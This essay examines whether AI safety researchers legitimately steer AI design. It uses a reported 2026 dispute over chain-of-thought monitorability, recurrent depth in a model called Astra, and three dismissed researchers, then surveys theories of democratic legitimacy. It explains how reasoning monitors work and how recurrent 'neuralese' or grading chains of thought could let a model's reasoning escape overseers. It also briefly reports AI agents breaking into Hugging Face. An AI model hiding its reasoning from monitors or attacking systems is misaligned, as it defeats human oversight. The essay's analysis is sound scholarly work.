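# Democratic legitimacy and the AI safety community's influence on how AI is built

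## How a few safety researchers influence the design of AI systems

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A large part of it is *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In much alignment work, researchers take a system's design as given and look for ways to make it behave as intended. Some researchers instead try to get companies to build AI in ways they think make it easier to align.

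When such an effort succeeds, it changes a technology that many people use but very few of them had any say in. Critics object that nobody elected the researchers, which is true, though nobody elected the executives they are trying to persuade either. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much power the researchers have, and the best evidence on that comes from a 2026 dispute at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

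### AI paradigms, and why some may be easier to align

An *AI paradigm* is a basic way of building AI systems. It covers the architecture (how the computation is laid out), the training method, and the form in which the system reasons. Nearly all leading systems share one architecture, the transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer processes the output of the layer below, and the top layer produces a word or part of a word. Until 2024, these systems did little more than make one pass through the layers for each word of the answer. In late 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps on a scratchpad before it answers, and other companies followed. These models kept the transformer architecture but changed the training method and the form of reasoning.

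Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* how training has changed. Under the older method, models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated. Developers of reasoning models rely much more on rewarding correct final answers, however the model reaches them.

The text on the scratchpad is the model's *chain of thought*. Companies wanted it because it made models better at mathematics and programming. A person, or more often a second AI program, can also read it and flag signs that the model is about to do something it should not. This safety benefit was a by-product, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes to luck. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or actions.

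The scratchpad is informative because of how the model computes. In one pass, the model can perform only as many sequential steps as it has layers, and it can carry an unfinished result from the top layer back to the bottom only as text. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with round numbers. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps to work out and the model has 100 layers, the model needs ten passes, and between passes it has to write its intermediate results in words, which an overseer can read.

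Korbak and his co-authors argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there because it learned to write from human text. The architecture guarantees only that the model writes something during these tasks. Whether it writes readable English depends on training, and further training could change that. Models also tend to write down their reasoning on tasks they could do without it, but Korbak and his co-authors rely less on this tendency because it could disappear more easily than a requirement of the architecture.

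Other designs would relax the constraint. *Recurrent depth* passes data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything down. Taken far enough, it would let a model reason at length in lists of thousands of numbers, which nobody can yet read reliably. Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese". People who value monitorability therefore want the industry to keep its current paradigm. Their effort is an example of *paradigm steering*, a deliberate attempt to make one paradigm win over another on the grounds that it is safer.

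Korbak and colleagues defend reading chains of thought only as one additional safety check, while the obvious alternative, reading a model's internal numbers directly, still needs research breakthroughs before anyone can rely on it. They say that reading chains of thought will catch some misbehaviour and miss some, and that a clean-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

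### Who belongs to the safety community

The *safety community* is a loose network of researchers, funders, non-profits and company staff who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It has no formal membership, and the people in it disagree publicly. The author list of the 2025 paper is a rough cross-section of its better-known names. Of the 41 people listed, 26 (nearly two thirds) worked for companies: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic. Six worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Eight came from small research organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of them. Only Yoshua Bengio signed purely as a university researcher. People putting pressure on the industry from outside were therefore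 a minority of the list.

The size of the AI safety community is hard to estimate, and the available counts measure different things. METR, one of the most prominent independent evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for standards for independent evaluation. A petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow AI development to a manageable pace, drew 1,386 signatures. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading AI companies, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

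Her rough guess implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Signing a petition takes much less commitment than working on safety for a living, so the figure is better read as a count of sympathisers. Together, the numbers suggest a core of hundreds of people and a wider circle of a thousand or more. That is small compared with the industry, but not negligible inside companies that depend on scarce researchers.

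### The means of influence, from weakest to strongest

A few safety researchers can influence how companies build AI in several ways. One sensible way to rank these methods is by how hard each would be for a company to ignore.

Publishing gives researchers the least influence, since a company can ignore a paper without consequence. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and its collaborators, described recurrent neuralese as a prelude to AI systems escaping human monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten, some readers accused its writers of misleading people with a hypothetical technology. Still, a well-timed publication can have large effects. In August 2026 METR reported on how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) had broken into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Wall Street Journal reporters,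 in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, credit METR's account with preparing the way for the first great national panic over AI safety. But METR could write it only because OpenAI had opened some of its internal records.

Funding research has a slower effect. It determines which questions researchers have already answered by the time a company chooses a design. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. An organisation with that much money can develop a new test of monitorability, but it cannot make a company run the test, let alone act on the score.

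Researchers can set norms inside companies, and this is where the monitorability effort has had the most visible results. OpenAI tested how monitorability changes with different kinds of training and published the results in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Four months later, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of the test material for others to use and called monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. (This is Miles Wang, not Jasmine Wang.) Jakub Pachocki and Bowen Baker, who were both on that release, had also signed the 2025 paper.

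OpenAI's response to a training mistake gives some idea of how seriously it took the norm. The company had accidentally graded some models on their chains of thought, which the 2025 authors had warned could make the text a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. OpenAI investigated, wrote up its findings and concluded that the damage was probably slight. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the accident would otherwise have caused him. The company checked itself against a standard it had helped to write and let outsiders see enough of its argument to assess it, but a norm of this kind lasts only as long as managers go on honouring it.

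Agreements between companies address a problem that a norm within one company cannot. Recurrent depth is commercially attractive because, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A company that forgoes it alone falls behind competitors that keep using it, which doesn't happen if they all forgo it.

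In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia voluntarily promised, in a White House document they signed, to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an outside auditor (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a joint standards body that would test models before release. Neither arrangement, as reported, commits anyone to a particular architecture.

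Law is the strongest means of influence because it binds even companies that object. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a register of evaluators. Both laws cover those who check AI systems and leave the design to the companies. Law can also take influence away. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours attacks at length a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, although he belongs to the same broad movement as many of Anthropic's staff. By his account, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and any order would lapse after 45 days. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

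Of these five means, only law requires the approval of officials whom voters can remove. The other four depend on persuasion, money and the consent of executives.

### The request of July 2025

The monitorability case began with publication and moved up this ranking within about a year. When the 2025 paper appeared, Korbak worked at the AI Security Institute and his co-first author, Mikita Balesni, worked at Apollo Research, another evaluator. Their co-authors included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Kokotajlo, Jasmine Wang and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Four others endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known scientists in the field.

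"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" makes mild requests. It asks developers of the most advanced models to "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability by building tests for it, publishing the results in system cards (the documents that companies release alongside a model), and taking the scores into account when deciding what to train and release. It lists new architectures among the threats to monitorability but does not ask anyone to renounce them. It says a developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, and should record its decision in the system card if it releases the model.

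They also allowed that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a training method that made a model much better aligned. They warned that a firm commitment to protect chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods. This is a very deferential way to influence AI design, because they left the decision with the company and asked it for reasons.

The authors addressed their recommendations to researchers and developers. They mentioned users only once, when they considered whether companies should show chains of thought to the public so that users could spot and report problems. They made no recommendation either way. They feared that a company whose models reason in public would come under pressure, for legal or reputational reasons, to train the reasoning to look respectable, which would ruin it as evidence. On this argument, public visibility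 can weaken expert oversight. The argument is plausible, but it means that the people best placed to check the reasoning are the company's own staff and whomever they let in.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang later joined OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, staff at several AI companies were discussing efforts to build more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such a change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written their own proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's scratchpad. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

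The 2025 paper recommended that each developer weigh monitorability against other benefits. The 2026 proposals went considerably further and would have ruled out a class of designs across the industry, which is paradigm steering in the full sense. They were circulating privately among people who knew their companies' technical secrets.

### Astra and the factor of two

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site *The Information* reported on Astra, the model that OpenAI was about to release. An anonymous source with knowledge of its development said that OpenAI had used recurrent depth. Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and Kokotajlo responded with expletives.

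Pachocki called the reporting "confused". He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

The reply is compressed enough to need unpacking. Depth here means the number of layers that data passes through before the model has to write something down. Astral Codex Ten explains it with a toy transformer of four layers. Without recurrence, data goes through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the depth is four. Now let layers 2 and 3 form a loop that the data goes round three times. The route becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Two layers are used once and two are used three times:

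depth = 2 + (2 × 3) = 8

The looped model has the same depth as an ordinary eight-layer transformer, since both run eight layers of processing between one written word and the next. It has less capacity, because it reuses its layers, while each extra layer in an ordinary transformer can hold new knowledge.

Pachocki argues that the loop matters only because of the depth it adds. Companies had been building deeper transformers for years, and few people had complained. If recurrence gives Astra at most twice the depth of GPT-4, then by his argument it does nothing that adding some layers would not. In the earlier example, a plan of 1,000 steps takes ten passes through a stack of 100 layers, and it would take five at an effective depth of 200. The model would write fewer notes that its overseers could read, but it would still have to write some. If the loop ran a thousand times, the model might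 not need to write any.

This is a fairly good answer to the charge that Astra reasons mainly in neuralese, provided that the number is right. Outsiders have trouble checking it. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, so "within a factor of two" compares two quantities that the company has not disclosed.

It is a weaker answer to people who worry about where the practice leads. Hashim reports that some of them think no company should take any step that might weaken monitorability, because the norm's value depends on nobody breaking it for the sake of performance. A company that has looped its layers a few times has the machinery to loop them more. Some of the limits on doing so are technical and may not last. Each extra pass uses computing power that could have gone into a longer chain of thought, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to loop until it has finished a problem.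 Pachocki himself voiced concern about setting off an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor, which suggests that he and his critics disagree more about how close Astra comes to that danger than about whether it is real.

The critics can cite OpenAI's own tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the company said Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But the tests compared two whole models, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

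### The dismissals

Within weeks of the story, OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak. By 1 October 2026, it had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). All three had co-written the 2025 paper.

The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of the firings. Security staff called the three researchers in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*, and the researchers deny ever giving any to anyone outside the company.

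Each of the three reports being given a different reason for the firing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes the real cause was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he calls the firings pretextual. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her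 access to it nearly a year earlier, and reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, that Signal was not the only reason, and that Wang's access to the mailbox was not in itself the problem. The company has not said what the breach consisted of.

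Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers have an obvious interest in having theirs believed. OpenAI may have legal reasons for its silence, and a company that suspects a leak of its most valuable secrets will investigate anyone who talks to the suspected leaker, whatever their opinions about safety. But OpenAI's explanation is too general to test, and the people it dismissed were leading the internal effort to restrict the kind of design the leak was about.

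The three then wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees with modest requests. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve monitorability, and to let its safety researchers keep talking with their peers elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. As thezvi remarks, it would have said so whether or not it did, so the statement is little evidence of agreement. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, the dismissals, whatever their motive, have weakened the norm-setting that had been the community's most effective tool.

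### Where the decision lay

OpenAI's leadership chose whatever recurrence Astra contains, judged for itself whether the result was monitorable enough, and decided how much to tell everyone else. The White House accord leaves that arrangement in place. In the wording that CNBC quotes, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The safety community had some part in the decision, since OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the 2025 paper, but he took part as an officer of the company and the paper did not bind him.

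The other researchers could object, but they had no vote or veto. Those inside the company could circulate a proposal or lobby a board member, and those outside could post on X. The employees among them also turned out not to have secure jobs. In the best-documented attempt so far, the group failed to impose its favoured architecture on even one company, which counts against the view that a few unelected experts are imposing theirs on the world.

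In an opinion piece in Business Day, the philosopher Galetti objects that a few key decision-makers, by which he means executives and shareholders, may be compromising everyone's safety. He suggests they did it to protect a stock-market flotation, but this is speculation, as he partly admits. Wiblin, who is part of the safety community, says of Anthropic's draft bill that the decision to gamble with everyone's lives should not rest with "a handful of people at one AI company", a cabinet secretary and a judge. Critics of the safety community make much the same complaint about its own influence.

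Nobody consulted the public, and people outside OpenAI heard about recurrent depth in Astra because someone leaked it. OpenAI then looked for the leaker. Even the outside assessors whom companies have begun to admit may not learn much more about such design choices. When Anthropic arranged to give METR's staff employee-like access, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them.

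## What legitimacy is, and when influence needs it

Some people object that OpenAI's leaders decided Astra's design among themselves, and others that unelected safety researchers pressed for a different one. Both objections are about legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of the word. An institution has *normative legitimacy* when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and setting penalties for breaking them. It has *sociological legitimacy* when people widely believe it has this right.

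People can be wrong about whether a government has the right to govern. In the first half of the twentieth century, most white citizens of Mississippi believed their state government had that right, but it did not, because it kept nearly all Black citizens from voting. People can also reject a government that does have the right. If an electoral commission counts the votes honestly but the losing party convinces half the country that the commission cheated, the winner has the right to govern but will find it very difficult to do so.

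In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, legitimacy is people's belief that an order is rightful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber cared about this belief because people who hold it support the order more steadily than people who obey out of habit or self-interest. A company can win that belief through advertising, without changing who decides or how. Public trust in OpenAI, or in its critics, is therefore weak evidence about who has the right to decide.

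Having the right to decide is also different from being right. Being correct about the dangers of recurrent depth would not give a researcher the right to ban it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people who disagree about justice still need institutions, and would never get any if each person supported only those that met their own ideal. A legitimate institution gives people a *content-independent* reason to comply, meaning one that holds whatever they think of the rule. If a legitimate legislature banned recurrent depth, a developer who thought the technique harmless would still have a reason to obey.

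### Persuasion, power and authority

A doctor who advises a patient with measles to stay home is using *influence*, because the patient can weigh the advice and go out anyway. A landlord who locks her in has *power* over her, because he changes her options whether she agrees or not. A health officer who orders her to stay in claims *authority*, the right to give an order that she ought to follow even if she thinks it unnecessary.

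People can claim authority without having it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Raz calls an authority effective if people go along with its claim to authority, and legitimate if that claim is true. His usual test of legitimacy is whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by using their own judgement. A health officer passes this test if she knows more about contagion than her patients do.

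On its own, this test is easy for experts to pass. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf sets a higher standard, at least for governments. Governments make decisions that bind everyone, carry them out with their members' resources and can enforce them with violence. Scharpf therefore argues in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) that arguments for their legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey, even for people who wanted something else.

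Someone who only persuades claims no such duty and needs no mandate. Any company could have read Greenblatt's proposal against more opaque designs and done nothing. If OpenAI had adopted it, OpenAI would have had to answer for the decision. But persuasion is exempt only while the listener exercises judgement. If an executive signs an adviser's recommendations without reading them, the adviser is in effect making the decisions, even without the formal authority to do so.

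Many decisions about AI design fall between persuading people and commanding them. OpenAI didn't order anyone to do anything when it chose Astra's architecture, but the choice affected how much of the model's reasoning an overseer can read. People who have never used ChatGPT share any resulting risk and have no way to decline it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar's account of private technological power covers such cases. He argues that power over others needs justifying even when its holder means well, because it threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together. To justify it, the holder must have a good purpose, exercise the power by a fair procedure, and be the right party to hold it. By this standard, OpenAI could be right about the safety of Astra's architecture and still owe the public an explanation of how it decided and why the decision was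 its to make. Researchers who got that architecture ruled out across the industry would owe the same explanation.

### Where democratic legitimacy comes from

Scharpf starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people. Government *by* the people gives *input legitimacy*, which means that binding decisions should come from what the members of a community actually want. Government *for* the people gives *output legitimacy*, which means that decisions should serve the community's common interest, above all by dealing with problems that members cannot solve individually, through the market or by voluntary cooperation.

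Scharpf's conditions for output legitimacy include constitutional rights, independent courts and office holders who answer to voters. He includes them because a majority can use its power against a minority, and officials can use theirs to benefit themselves and their friends. A benevolent dictator who happened to choose well would not meet these conditions, so good results alone are not enough for output legitimacy.

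A government can also lose legitimacy by failing to act. In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) treats a government's capacity to solve problems as part of its democratic legitimacy, so economic integration weakens both when it weakens that capacity. A government that leaves AI design to companies because it lacks the expertise to do anything else has a similar problem, since it may be unable to protect its voters even if they elected it fairly.

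The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third kind, *throughput legitimacy*, which concerns the decision-making process that comes between people's wishes and the results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she writes that it depends on how efficient, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is, and on whether those who run it are accountable. She calls this governing *with* the people.

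Strength in one of the three kinds of legitimacy does not always make up for weakness in another. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report that scholars commonly assume good results can make up for a lack of participation, and that citizens' approval can make up for poor results. A good process cannot make up for either problem, but a corrupt or biased one casts doubt on everything else.

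Most arguments for paradigm steering appeal to output. If keeping AI reasoning readable prevents a disaster, everyone gains, including people who never heard of the decision. But a disaster that doesn't happen leaves little evidence of what prevented it, so supporters of readable reasoning will credit their policy and opponents will say there was never any danger. Schmidt and Wood regard throughput as indispensable where the results of a policy are indeterminate, especially in the short term. Architecture decisions fit that description because companies have to make them long before anyone knows the results.

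### Institutions that no electorate controls

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which makes rules for much of the world but isn't elected by a world electorate. They reject the simplest test, that such a body is legitimate if states have consented to it. Many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy of their own to pass on. Weak democracies can hardly refuse to join the WTO, given how much they would lose by staying out. Even where consent is real, the chain from a voter to an international official is so long that the voter's influence nearly vanishes. They also reject the demand for global democracy, because the world has neither the political institutions nor the shared public debate that global democracy would need.

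They instead propose a *complex standard*. Its democratic part is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Without that consent, there is a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate.

Three further conditions concern the institution's conduct. It must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do much better. It must also have integrity, meaning that what it does roughly matches the goals and procedures it professes. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these conditions it meets, and the more fully it meets them, but they do not make the conditions absolute.

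Because insiders know more than outsiders, the last part of the standard requires the institution to give public reasons for its important policies and release enough information for outsiders to check its conduct, dispute its goals and argue about whom it should answer to. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong. An institution that persistently withholds the required information is presumed illegitimate for that reason alone.

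An AI company is not an international organisation, and it makes rules for far fewer people. But there is precedent for extending the standard, since Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. For OpenAI, the demand for information is the main difficulty. The company has not published either of the depths that Pachocki compared when defending Astra. It can reply that competitors would exploit the figures. That is a fair reason for some secrecy, and Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, but the company is still asking people to trust it without the information they would need to check its claims.

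This standard also requires independent outside organisations to collect the information, test it and put it in a form others can use, because the institution cannot do this for itself. METR did this when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Such work makes the companies easier to judge, but it does not give METR a right to make rules for them.

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish three sources of influence that people often call authority. *Epistemic authority* rests on being a trusted judge of what counts as knowledge, *market authority* on economic power, and *moral authority* on a mission that people generally regard as good. Large AI companies have the first two. They publish much of the research that regulators read, and politicians listen to them because of their size.

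Erman and Furendal define a *democratic agent* as someone who decides on behalf of others because those others have authorised it. Voters can give this authorisation directly, as when Europeans elect the European Parliament, or an elected body can delegate it. Neither voters nor elected bodies have authorised technology companies in this way. A company that faithfully passed on the public's worries would still lack authorisation. It could at most be an *agent of democracy*, which practises values such as transparency and inclusion and makes later democratisation easier. Erman and Furendal add that some companies may profess these values only to win customers' trust.

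The argument applies equally to safety organisations. An independent evaluator may be more expert than a legislature and less self-interested than a company, but it still decides only for itself. Governments could, however, delegate monitoring tasks to evaluators, which they probably won't do with companies. Erman and Furendal point to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law. California's register of evaluators might become a small step towards such a mandate if a later law attached legal consequences to registered evaluators' findings.

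Erman and Furendal argue that authorisation matters, and not only whether AI turns out well, because judging governance only by its outcomes takes the agenda as given and ignores who set it. In the Astra dispute, both sides wanted capable models that people could oversee, but they disagreed about how much oversight to give up for how much capability. Experts can tell people how much capability they would gain by giving up a given amount of oversight, but not how much oversight they should be willing to give up.

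### Who must have a say

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to argue that citizens must have the right to deliberate about the goals of AI systems and the data they use, because these systems influence who gets a loan or a university place. Under the rival *all-subjected principle*, the people who should have a say are those the decision binds, such as those who must obey a law.

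The difference matters because a decision can affect more people than it binds. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France. French workers were affected by the bank's decisions, but they were not subject to the bank and had no vote in Germany, whose institutions gave it legitimacy.

The all-affected principle is hard to apply before a decision is made. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether it covers people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that limiting it to the actually affected is circular, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who takes part. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin defends including everyone whom any possible decision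 could affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

Deciding who should vote is especially hard for AI design, because it requires first answering a technical question that divides the experts. If recurrent depth is harmless, it matters mainly to OpenAI's customers and competitors, but if it hides a dangerous system from its overseers, it matters to everyone alive. Including everyone who might be affected avoids this difficulty, but it requires a world electorate, which Buchanan and Keohane say does not exist.

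Many of the people an AI disaster could affect have not been born. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that this is not a problem for the all-affected principle. He holds that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so nobody has to include them. This sounds absurd, but philosophers have a familiar argument for it. Large choices change who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who live after a bad choice would never have existed after a better one. The bad choice therefore has not left them worse off than they would have been.

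Even if the argument works, it has little force for AI. Today's ten-year-olds will live with systems that companies are designing now, and they can't vote either. Most people would also think it wrong to leave distant descendants a world run by machines they cannot control, whether or not any particular descendant would have grounds for complaint. If it is wrong, the duty to those descendants must rest on something other than their claim to a say.

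The all-subjected principle needs no world electorate, but it gives people no say in many of the decisions they care about. Because Astra's architecture binds nobody outside OpenAI, the principle gives nobody outside OpenAI a vote on it. An American ban on recurrent depth would bind developers in the United States, so Americans would have a say, but a Kenyan exposed to the same risk would not. The principle also has an odd result for future people, who will be bound by any law still in force although they had no part in making it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the most credible version of the principle and conclude that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case.

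In practice, the two principles work better as answers to separate questions. People bound by a decision have a claim to vote on it or on who makes it. People it could seriously harm have a claim to be told about it, to object, and to have their basic interests protected. This is less than the all-affected principle requires, but existing institutions can offer it to foreigners, and guardians can speak for the unborn.

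### Five acts, from a warning to a law

Suppose a group of safety researchers wants to keep the industry from using recurrent depth. It could publish a warning, fund a rival architecture, get one company to adopt a rule against it, get all the leading companies to agree to the rule, or get a legislature to enact it. Each option leaves other people less freedom to decide for themselves than the one before it.

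Publishing a warning requires no mandate. Daniel Kokotajlo and his collaborators needed nobody's permission to publish *AI 2027*, even though a widely read forecast can change what governments do. If possible effects on the world were enough to require a vote, nobody could say anything important without one. That is a good reason to require a mandate for control over other people, not merely for effects on them. Authors still owe their readers honesty about the evidence. A reputation for good judgement will make their warning more effective, but they don't need one to publish it.

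Funding a rival architecture usually needs no mandate either. If a foundation pays a university group to develop a more readable alternative to today's reasoning models, companies gain an option they can ignore. The foundation has a responsibility to consider side effects, because an architecture that was also more capable could speed up AI development. But that responsibility is about spending its own money prudently, and it doesn't yet give the foundation a right to tell anyone what to build.

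The hard case is a funder so dominant that its grants in effect decide which research exists. Imagine ten funders, each with a 30 per cent chance of accepting an unusual proposal, who judge independently. The chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

With only one funder, an unusual proposal has a 0.30 chance of being funded, so most fail even if the funder's staff are no worse at judging proposals than anyone else. If ten funders talk constantly and share the same opinions, the chance will be closer to 0.30 than to the 0.97 that ten independent funders would give.

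Such a funder still commands nobody, so under the all-subjected principle nobody is entitled to a vote on its grants. The funder's defenders can add that most of the research would not exist without its money, which may well be true. But the funder has power over researchers who have nowhere else to apply, and over everyone who relies on their findings. A legislature that asks experts about the safest architecture will hear mostly about the architectures that the funder chose to fund research on.

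This power needs throughput legitimacy. The funder should publish its criteria, explain its refusals, disclose ties between its staff and its grantees, and let outsiders review its record. Electing its board would be an odd remedy, since it is hard to say who the voters would be. A public funder with different priorities would help more, because it would reduce the dominance itself.

When one company adopts a training norm, such as OpenAI's norm against grading models on their chains of thought, it exercises authority over its employees and power over others. The employees accepted the managers' right to set such rules when they took their jobs. Customers who dislike the result can go to a competitor, so the company does not need an electorate's approval to set the norm. People who are not its customers can't escape the risk that way, and on Lazar's account they are owed a justification.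 Throughput legitimacy is again the minimum, so the company should publish the norm and its reasons, test whether it follows the norm, and give independent assessors enough access to check. Korbak and his co-authors asked for roughly this in 2025.

Dropping the norm that AI reasoning should be readable needs the same justification as keeping it. Critics who demand a mandate from people trying to preserve readable reasoning, but not from those replacing it, treat a company's freedom to build what it likes as if it were neutral.

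An agreement among all the leading companies is different because customers can no longer switch to a company that decided otherwise, and a developer who disagrees has few other places to work. If a chip supplier such as Nvidia joined and refused to sell to companies that broke its terms, the agreement would bind even companies that had never signed it. It would then work much like regulation. It might also break competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to prevent this kind of private rule-making.

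The complex standard fits this case better than it fits a single company. An agreement could do well on benefits, since no company acting alone can stop a race towards models that nobody can monitor. It would do badly on openness if the companies negotiated it in private and kept their architectures secret, as they do now. It would also lack the continuing consent of democratic governments. On Erman and Furendal's argument, the companies cannot make up for that by consulting widely, because they have no public authority to exercise. They would need throughput legitimacy and at least some input legitimacy, which a public body could supply by approving the agreement after open hearings and keeping the power to revoke it. In an emergency the companies might reasonably act before approval, but the case for going without it would weaken the longer the agreement lasted.

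A law needs all three kinds. It binds people who opposed it, and the state can punish them for disobeying. It therefore needs input from voters through representatives they can remove. It also needs a process in which developers and other opponents can make their case, with courts to check the outcome. Finally, it must have a reasonable prospect of working and must not violate people's rights. Safety researchers can testify, draft clauses and lobby without a mandate of their own as long as legislators remain free to refuse them.

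Even a well-made law would not be fully legitimate for people outside the country that passed it. If most of the leading AI companies are American, an American law on AI architecture will determine which architectures much of the world uses. Buchanan and Keohane see democracies' tendency to disregard foreigners as a deep flaw, and look to international institutions and cross-border organisations to correct it. Hearing from foreign governments before the vote would help a little, and a treaty would help more.

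The best available protection for future people is that somebody can undo the decision. If the danger proves imaginary, a legislature can repeal a ban on recurrent depth, though AI will have been slower or more expensive for some years. If the ban was needed and nobody passed it, the systems a later legislature wants to regulate may already be beyond anyone's control. This asymmetry favours caution only to the extent that the danger is real, and the experts disagree about that.

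## The charge of technocratic overreach, premise by premise

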